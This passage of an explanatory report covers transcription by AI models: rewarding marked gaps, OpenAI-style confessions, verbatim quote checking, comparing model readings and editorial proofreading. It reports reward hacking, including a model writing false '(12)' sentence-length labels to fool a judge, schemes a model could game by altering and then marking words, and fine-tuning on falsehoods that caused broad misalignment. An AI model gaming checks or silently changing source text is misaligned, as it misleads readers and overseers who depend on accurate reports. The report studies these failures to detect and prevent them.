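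Training began with worked examples in which reasoning about what is visible comes before the answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based on the three classes of character described earlier. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely hidden "ti". The model should report six clear letters and one damaged but readable letter, then write the word with a blank in place of "ti".

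The reward compares three things with the correct answer: the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text. For each it computes

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

and takes a weighted sum, which it reduces if the model miscounts the characters. A model that writes "Beautiful" in full gets two of nine letters wrong, so its final text scores 0.78 instead of 1. That looks like a mild penalty for inventing letters. But the training algorithm samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the group's average. If most of the answers fill the gap and one leaves it blank, the blank one gets a strong push.

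He and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 20.0 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| After worked examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
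| After reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points. Most of the gain came from the worked examples, and reinforcement learning added about 6 points. Rewarding all three parts mattered, as the score on unclear characters was 44.2 when only clear characters were rewarded and 54.1 when only the final text was. The model did about as well as before on ordinary reading tests.

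There are reasons to doubt that the 28 points measure a difference in guessing. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, and reliance on expectations wouldn't explain that. It may have had trouble sorting its answer into the required classes, a format only the trained model had practised. The figures for the original Qwen model are also uncertain, because the published results for its smallest and largest versions are identical. The three scores measure similarity, so they don't show how many hidden letters each model invented. The experiment makes a good case that training can improve how a model handles damaged text, but a count of filled gaps would be better evidence that it guesses less.

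Training a model to read difficult text better has a different aim and may not reduce guessing. Tang and Shin found that the smaller Hawkeye model added fewer words that weren't on the object, mostly because it produced fewer endless repetitions. On very small text, these fell from 14.3% of frames to 7.2%. In outputs without repetitions, the share of added words was about the same as before.

### How sure a model should be before it guesses

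A simple reward shows what makes guessing worthwhile. Suppose a model gets +1 for a right guess, −c for a wrong one and 0 for marking a gap. If its guess is right with probability p, guessing pays on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong guess (c) | Guess only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

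The last row has the same threshold as the earlier quoted-contract example. The first row describes any scoring system that gives a gap and a wrong guess the same score. Under such a system, a model should always guess.

The character error rate is worse still if the reference contains the lost letter. A wrong letter counts as one error, but "[?]" counts as three, because it substitutes one character and adds two. Training a model to minimise that rate would teach it never to mark a gap. The reference for a literal transcription therefore needs a gap mark wherever a careful person couldn't read the page. KIE-HVQA follows this principle, so even a correct guess at a hidden letter loses points. A reward with a threshold is better for restoring inscriptions, where readers want good guesses.

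A model can also offer a guess and mark it as one. Suppose c = 4 and a marked guess earns +0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The model then scores best by leaving a gap when its confidence is below 50%, marking a guess between 50% and 87.5%, and giving an unmarked reading above that. Changing the rewards moves these thresholds.

A model can't raise its score by marking everything as a guess. If c = 4 and the model reads a clear letter correctly 99% of the time, an unmarked reading earns an average of 0.95, a marked guess earns 0.49 and a gap earns nothing. Overconfidence also lowers the score. If only 60% of the model's unmarked readings are right, it loses an average of 1 point on each, so training should make it give fewer of them. This may not carry over to new material. A model that has learned when its readings of printed receipts are reliable could still be overconfident about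 eighteenth-century handwriting.

### Training a model to report its own changes

A model that has changed a word can still admit it. OpenAI has trained models to make similar admissions, which it calls *confessions*. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model first answers as usual, then writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, whether the first answer did it, and any doubts or judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the first answer.

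The idea depends on honesty being the easier way to earn the second reward. A model that has cheated on a hard programming task can point to the line where it cheated, which a judge can verify quickly, and this takes less work than inventing a convincing denial.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In a follow-up on types of misbehaviour not included in the training, confession training made models more likely to admit a fault clearly, though results on one test appeared to get worse.

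A model asked for a literal transcription could be trained to copy the page and then list every word it had changed, supplied or doubted. If trainers planted errors in the page, a program could check the list against it, so the reward wouldn't depend on a judge's opinion.

But Barak and colleagues also found that models are less likely to confess faults that come from confusion than deliberate ones. That is a serious limit here, because a model that misreads "theme" as "them" may have nothing to report, whereas one that decides to modernise a page can probably report doing so. Confessions also depend on what developers thought to ask, so a request to list spelling corrections might not reveal an invented name.

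The reward for marking a change must not exceed the penalty for making it. If a model loses 1 point for each word it alters and gains 2 for each alteration it marks, it can earn points by altering words on purpose and marking them. A safer scheme gives 0 for an exact copy, −1 for a marked change and −5 for an unmarked one. An exact copy then scores highest, and a model that has made a change still scores higher if it marks it.

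A model can also cover for its changes by adding a general warning to every page, such as "some spellings may differ from the original," which doesn't identify any change. Requiring a mark for each altered word prevents this, and the precision score described earlier falls if the model marks words it copied correctly.

### Training a model to say what it takes to be false

Training on altered documents can make a model too willing to repeat them. If every example rewards the passage's answer, the model may tell someone who asks for the capital of France that it is Lyon because a web page in the prompt says so. Developers could reduce this risk by using the same false passage with different questions, so that the model learns to pay attention to the question as well as the document. If asked "What does the passage give as the capital?", the model should answer "Lyon". If asked "What is the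 capital?", it should answer "Paris" and note that the passage is wrong.

Training a model to contradict what it has learned carries a stranger risk. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In examples from a smaller model, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the most wrong has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

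Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then asked the trained models unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers (broadly, those that were harmful or untrustworthy). For models trained on mathematics, the rate rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The trained models gave wrong answers when asked directly, but still assigned the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

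A second experiment supports that explanation. The researchers chose 12 facts about recent events that the model had learned well and trained it to state a false version of each, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model whose prompt described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The second set led the trained model to accept the falsehood more fully and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two sets also differed in wording, so the result isn't conclusive. An ordinary safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, so developers might not notice the problem before training.

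Context-DPO also trains models to state falsehoods that they could contradict from memory, such as that Komšić is president. But its examples include the passage, which gives the model a reason for the answer, and it uses preference pairs, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test. Their results are a reason to check models trained with Context-DPO for misalignment, but not evidence that those models are misaligned.

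Attribution might avoid the harm. "The passage names Komšić as president" is true, so a model can output it without contradicting what it has learned. If misalignment comes from stating as fact what the model still represents as false, attributed answers shouldn't cause it. The experiments can't confirm this, because the prompts used to generate the mathematics and trivia answers banned hedging and phrases such as "according to". Training the model to represent the falsehood as true wouldn't solve the problem for literal reports, because it would then repeat the error to people who never saw the document.

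Copying misprints is probably less risky than answering from false documents. A model that transcribes the misprint "theme" correctly reports what is printed without making any claim about the world.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same altered passages, the first with bare answers, the second with attributed answers, and the third with attributed answers and a warning. A fourth copy would train on unaltered passages as a control. They would then ask each copy unrelated questions, as well as questions about the altered facts without supplying the passages. In the meantime, developers can keep the document in every training example and attribute its claims in every preferred answer. This has little downside, because attributed answers are also clearer for the reader.

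## Checking a report when no correct copy exists

In real work, nobody has a list of planted errors to compare a model's output with. The person checking it has only the source, the output and limited time, so it makes sense to start by reducing the amount of text to check.

### Let a program do the copying

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article two days after publishing it. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) says the article attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real person. According to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter was trying to use an AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". Searching the original source for each quotation would have quickly shown that the quotations were not in it.

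If the source is digital text, a program can do this search. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a summarising system in which the model copies out the words that support each claim, and a program searches the source for that exact string. The system doesn't rely on the model to locate the words, because models miscount positions. If the program can't find a quotation, it drops the claim. It found 97% of the quotations that Claude Opus 4.8 copied and about 90% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model.

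An exact search should ignore a few differences, such as line breaks and curly versus straight quotation marks, and treat every other difference as a failure. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for each piece separately and check that the pieces appear in the right order.

When Guan's program finds no exact match, it accepts the closest passage that is at least 85% similar. The system described in *OpenNovelty* (2026), which judges how new a research paper's ideas are, accepts quotations with a matching score above 0.6. Near matches are useful for finding a passage, but they don't show that the wording is right. On a measure like Guan's, "The directors did approve the payment" is 95% similar to "The directors did not approve the payment". So once the program has found the passage, it should discard the model's copy and show the reader the exact text from the source.

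A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim attached to it. In Guan's test, people judged only 89% of the claims to be fully supported by the cited text. The short quotations did make checking faster, with people taking an average of 9 seconds per claim, compared with 31 seconds when a system cited whole passages.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only text copied from them. The model can't change the wording, but it can still choose the wrong passage. In a small test, about a third of the words the best model selected lay outside the passages researchers had marked as relevant. A string match also checks a quotation only against the stored text, which may differ from the printed page, as "COvID" did in the DAISY Consortium's report.

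### Long copies are rarely perfect

A model that copies almost every token correctly can still be unlikely to copy a long text without a mistake. If it gets each token wrong with probability e, the chance that a copy of T tokens has no errors is roughly

(1 − e)ᵀ

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why models struggle to copy long lists of data into code. With e = 0.00001, the chance that a copy of 10,000 tokens is perfect is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The table shows how quickly this chance changes.

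| Errors per token (e) | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In one test, 11 open models had to write a program containing every number from a list exactly. The lists had 100, 300 or 500 numbers, each about 28 digits long. With 100 numbers, some models nearly always succeeded, and gpt-oss-120b succeeded in every run. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs produced a perfect copy.

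The formula can't explain a drop that sharp. Gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes in about 200 runs with 100 numbers, so its failure rate at that length was probably below 1.5%. At the same rate per number, it should have copied 300 numbers perfectly at least 95% of the time. Its best runs included 269 of the 300 numbers and 271 of the 500, which suggests something stopped the output at a fixed length. Haque and colleagues also suspect such a limit but couldn't confirm it. Other runs failed differently, as 45% of those with 300 numbers contained none of the numbers. The results are evidence that a model's success with short lists doesn't guarantee success with long ones, but they are weaker evidence of where the limit now lies, because the best current models are stronger than the ones tested.

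A program with 31 missing numbers may run normally and print a wrong total. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a separate file and having the model write only the code that loads it. If the numbers must appear in the code, another program can count them and compare a checksum, a short value computed from the text that almost certainly changes if any character does. That program should calculate the checksum from the original file, because a model that miscopied the data could also get the checksum wrong.

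### Compare several readings

A scanned page has no characters for a program to copy, but several models can transcribe it, and a program can list where their transcriptions differ. Where two transcriptions have different words, at least one is wrong.

*When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (Humphries, 2026) describes the test mentioned earlier, in which this method found 106 of 139 errors. Humphries used 10,060 words of English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. His main transcription came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had a word error rate of 4.42%, or 1.33% if mistakes in capitals and punctuation are ignored, as they are in the count of 139. He flagged every place where Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7, which had similar overall scores, disagreed with that transcription.

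A person who checked only the flagged places, about 4% of the text, could find 76% of the errors. Correcting those errors lowered the word error rate to 0.33%. When capitals and punctuation were counted, the rate fell only to 3.53%, so someone who needs those exactly as written would still have a lot to correct.

Humphries had a correct transcription, so he could count the errors that the comparison missed. Without one, a comparison measures only disagreement. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares the output of two OCR engines on 400,000 scanned pages and notes that this can't give either engine's error rate. The disagreement rate does give a minimum for the two error rates combined. If two transcriptions differ on 4% of words, their error rates must add up to at least 4%, so at least one has an error rate of 2% or more. It doesn't give a maximum, because both transcriptions may have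 the same wrong word.

Disagreement may still be a better guide to errors than a model's own confidence. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), models classified aviation safety incidents from two written records of each one. Cases where the two records led to different answers included more of the errors than an equal number of the model's least confident answers. Transcription is a different task, but transcribers also have to choose what to check first.

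### The errors on which models agree

The 33 errors that Humphries's comparison missed were places where all three models had made the same mistake. About a third were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and damaged words. For the damaged words, the models often differed from the reference only in how they marked the damage. The rest included three wrong dates or numbers, two added words and five missing ones.

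Humphries considers the remaining errors insignificant. That is fair for a historian who wants to search the letters, but not for one who studies spelling, because the changes that are hardest to notice were still there after the comparison.

Comparing models' readings works well when the models make mistakes independently. If two models each misread a word one time in a hundred, both will misread it only about once in 10,000 times, and they may well write different wrong words. But if a misprint is so odd that each model corrects it nine times in ten, both will correct it at least 81% of the time, and comparing their readings won't reveal it. Models with similar training make similar predictions, which is why several of the DAISY Consortium's tools changed "theme" to "them". Two of Humphries's three models also came from the same company.

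Running one model twice is an even weaker check. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, had Claude transcribe medieval Latin court records twice. He flagged lines where the two versions differed by more than about 5% of their characters, and lines where both were far from the output of a specialised handwriting recogniser. This was a sensible way to remove doubtful lines from training data, but a correction the model makes every time would appear in both versions, and a change of one or two letters would usually be too small to trigger either flag.

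A system with little or no language model is better for the second reading. Traditional OCR kept "theme", and in tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues it handled scrambled letters better than vision-language models did. In its own checks, the DAISY Consortium compared language models' output with that of tools that don't reword text. If those tools agreed on a word and a language model's output differed, the consortium treated the word as a probable change and looked at the printed page.

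The method needs fairly clean print. On the Uruguayan microfilm in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, even the better traditional system typically got a quarter of the words wrong, so a person would have to check thousands of false alarms. Flagging a word only when two traditional engines agree with each other should remove many of these false alarms. For handwriting, a recogniser trained on exact transcriptions from the same period could replace the traditional engines, though it may also have learned some bias towards likely words.

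Software that looks only at the transcription can't reliably show whether it matches the document. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a small model that marks words likely to be OCR errors without needing a correct copy. It is useful for finding garbled words such as "tbe". But if the document says "theme" where "them" was meant, a tool like this would have no reason to mark a transcription that says "them", and it might mark one that correctly copies "theme".

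### A corrector must see the source

Asking a model to fix the mistakes in a transcription can introduce new ones, whether it is the model that made the transcription or a different one. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage in transcripts of speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own drafts and those of a separate speech recogniser, with and without the recording. The table shows how many error-free drafts had at least one error afterwards.

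| Recordings | Own draft, no audio | Own draft, with audio | Other recogniser's draft, no audio | Other recogniser's draft, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the audio, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another case, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". With only the text, the model changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid, but it got the right drug when it also had the recording.

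Much of this damage did not show up in the overall error rate. On the medical dictation, correcting drafts without the audio lowered the word error rate by 0.88 percentage points, although the model broke slightly more words than it repaired. The rate fell because the model also removed about a quarter of the extra words in the drafts, largely by joining split words such as "post operative". Some of its repairs were good guesses that it didn't make when it had the audio, such as changing "forxa" to the drug name "Forxiga". But a doctor would not accept the wrong drug in one record in return for the correction of a visible misspelling in another.

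The comparison has some weaknesses. The prompts differed as well as the audio, though the text-only prompt was stricter, with an instruction to leave anything uncertain unchanged. Some of the "broken" drafts had only spelling differences, and few of the natural recordings had error-free drafts. Voxtral, an open model that rarely changed anything without the audio, didn't show the same pattern, so the risk is greatest with a model that edits freely. Levchenko's tests on Russian books had similar results with page images, so a corrector should always have the recording or the page.

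Seeing the source doesn't guarantee an improvement. Humphries reports that a second model with the page images used to make transcriptions much better, but that recent models introduce about as many errors as they fix. Simple arithmetic helps to explain this. If q is the share of sentences that are already right, a corrector improves more sentences than it breaks only if

(1 − q) × share of faulty sentences improved > q × share of correct sentences broken

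At the break rates for the model's own medical drafts, if 80% of sentences are already right, a corrector without the source has to improve more than 51% of the faulty ones to improve more sentences than it breaks. A corrector with the source has to improve more than 9%. If 95% are already right, the corrector with the source has to improve more than 44%, and the one without it breaks more sentences than it improves even if it improves every faulty one. In Kudryavtsev and colleagues' tests, the corrector without the source improved only 24–28% of its faulty drafts.

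A second model should return a list of proposed changes, each with its location, without editing the transcription itself. A person can then accept the good ones, and the model can't alter anything else.

### How editors proofread

Scholarly editors have always had to check their transcriptions without a correct one to compare them with. In *From Transcriptions to Editorial Texts*, another chapter of their guide, Kline and Perdue recommend proofreading in pairs. One person reads the source aloud, including the punctuation, while the other follows the transcription. The reader doesn't look at the transcription, so it can't influence what they read. One person comparing two texts by eye is more likely to skip a line, although a ruler under each line helps.

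Kline and Perdue also advise making the final check against the source as late as possible, because editors get better at reading a writer's hand over weeks or months. Every project should log who changed what and when. If two people can't meet, one can record the reading and the other can listen later.

These routines also suit a model's transcriptions. If the checker sees the model's "them" first, the printed "theme" is easy to miss. Having software read the transcription aloud while someone follows the page has the same drawback, and it won't reveal "cats" for "Catts" because they sound alike. For the most important words, it is safer to type what is on the page without looking at the model's version and let a program compare the two versions.

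Two independent proofreadings also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one person finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. The second person found 60% of the errors the first person found, so their 30 are probably about 60% of all the errors, which would make the total about 50. Together they found 46, leaving about 4. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Silent corrections are harder to find than garbled words, so the number missed is likely to be higher.

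### Four readings of a president's letters

*Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) describes how a project that publishes letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore transcribes them. A student or editor types each letter and proofreads it against the original. An editor who didn't type it proofreads it again, and the second editor proofreads it after that. The director then settles any remaining doubts, if necessary by sending someone to the archive. At least two people are involved, and they go through each manuscript at least four times.

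The director tried Gemini 3 Pro on some of the letters and was impressed. It read nearly every word of a page by Thurlow Weed, a politician with terrible handwriting. But in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills, it changed "Vetos" to "Votes", a common word that drastically alters the meaning. It had trouble with old punctuation and capitals, left out underlining and seldom marked a word as uncertain. When the director asked about a word that the writer had written over, its answer contradicted the director's correct reading.

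He gives no error counts, so the test can't show how often any of this happens. He concludes that a model may produce the first draft but that the project must still do every later proofreading. He doesn't expect this to save much time. That much checking is reasonable for an edition that people may rely on for a century, but few offices could read every invoice four times.

### What to check first

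With less time, a checker should start with the words whose errors would do the most harm and be the hardest to notice:

- names of people, places, organisations and drugs
- numbers, including units, decimal points and minus signs
- dates
- negations, such as "not", "never" and "without"
- passages that read more smoothly than the rest of the document

A program can list most of the names, numbers, dates and negations in a transcription so that a person can compare each one with the page. This comparison won't reveal a "not" that the model left out, so the person should also look through the page for negations and check that the transcription has them. Totals and check digits can point to a wrong number, but the mistake may be in the original, so the person has to check the page to see whether the model made it.

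Smooth passages are harder to list, but one clue is a sudden lack of mistakes. If a writer misspells about five words a page and the mistakes are spread at random, fewer than one page in a hundred should have none. Several pages in a row without mistakes suggest that the model has been correcting the spelling. A common word that nearly fits, as "Votes" did, is also worth checking, because it may have replaced a name or technical term.

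Isom's court records show why these checks are needed even when the error rate is low. In one case, only about 6% of the words in the final text were wrong, but a dispute over a single bullock had become a dispute over "goods". The model also offered alternative readings for doubtful names, but the correct surname, Calney, wasn't among them.

Checking only the likely trouble spots leaves the rest of the text unexamined, so the checker should also compare a random sample of it with the page. As with planted errors, the error rate could be about 1% even if 300 randomly chosen words contain no mistakes.

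Checking a transcription is much easier if the image stays next to the text. Humphries built an interface that shows the two side by side and highlights each flagged word in both, so a check takes only a few seconds. Anyone who passes the transcription on should include the images, the model's original output and the record of corrections. A later reader who doubts a word can then look at the page, and can tell whether the model or a person chose that reading.
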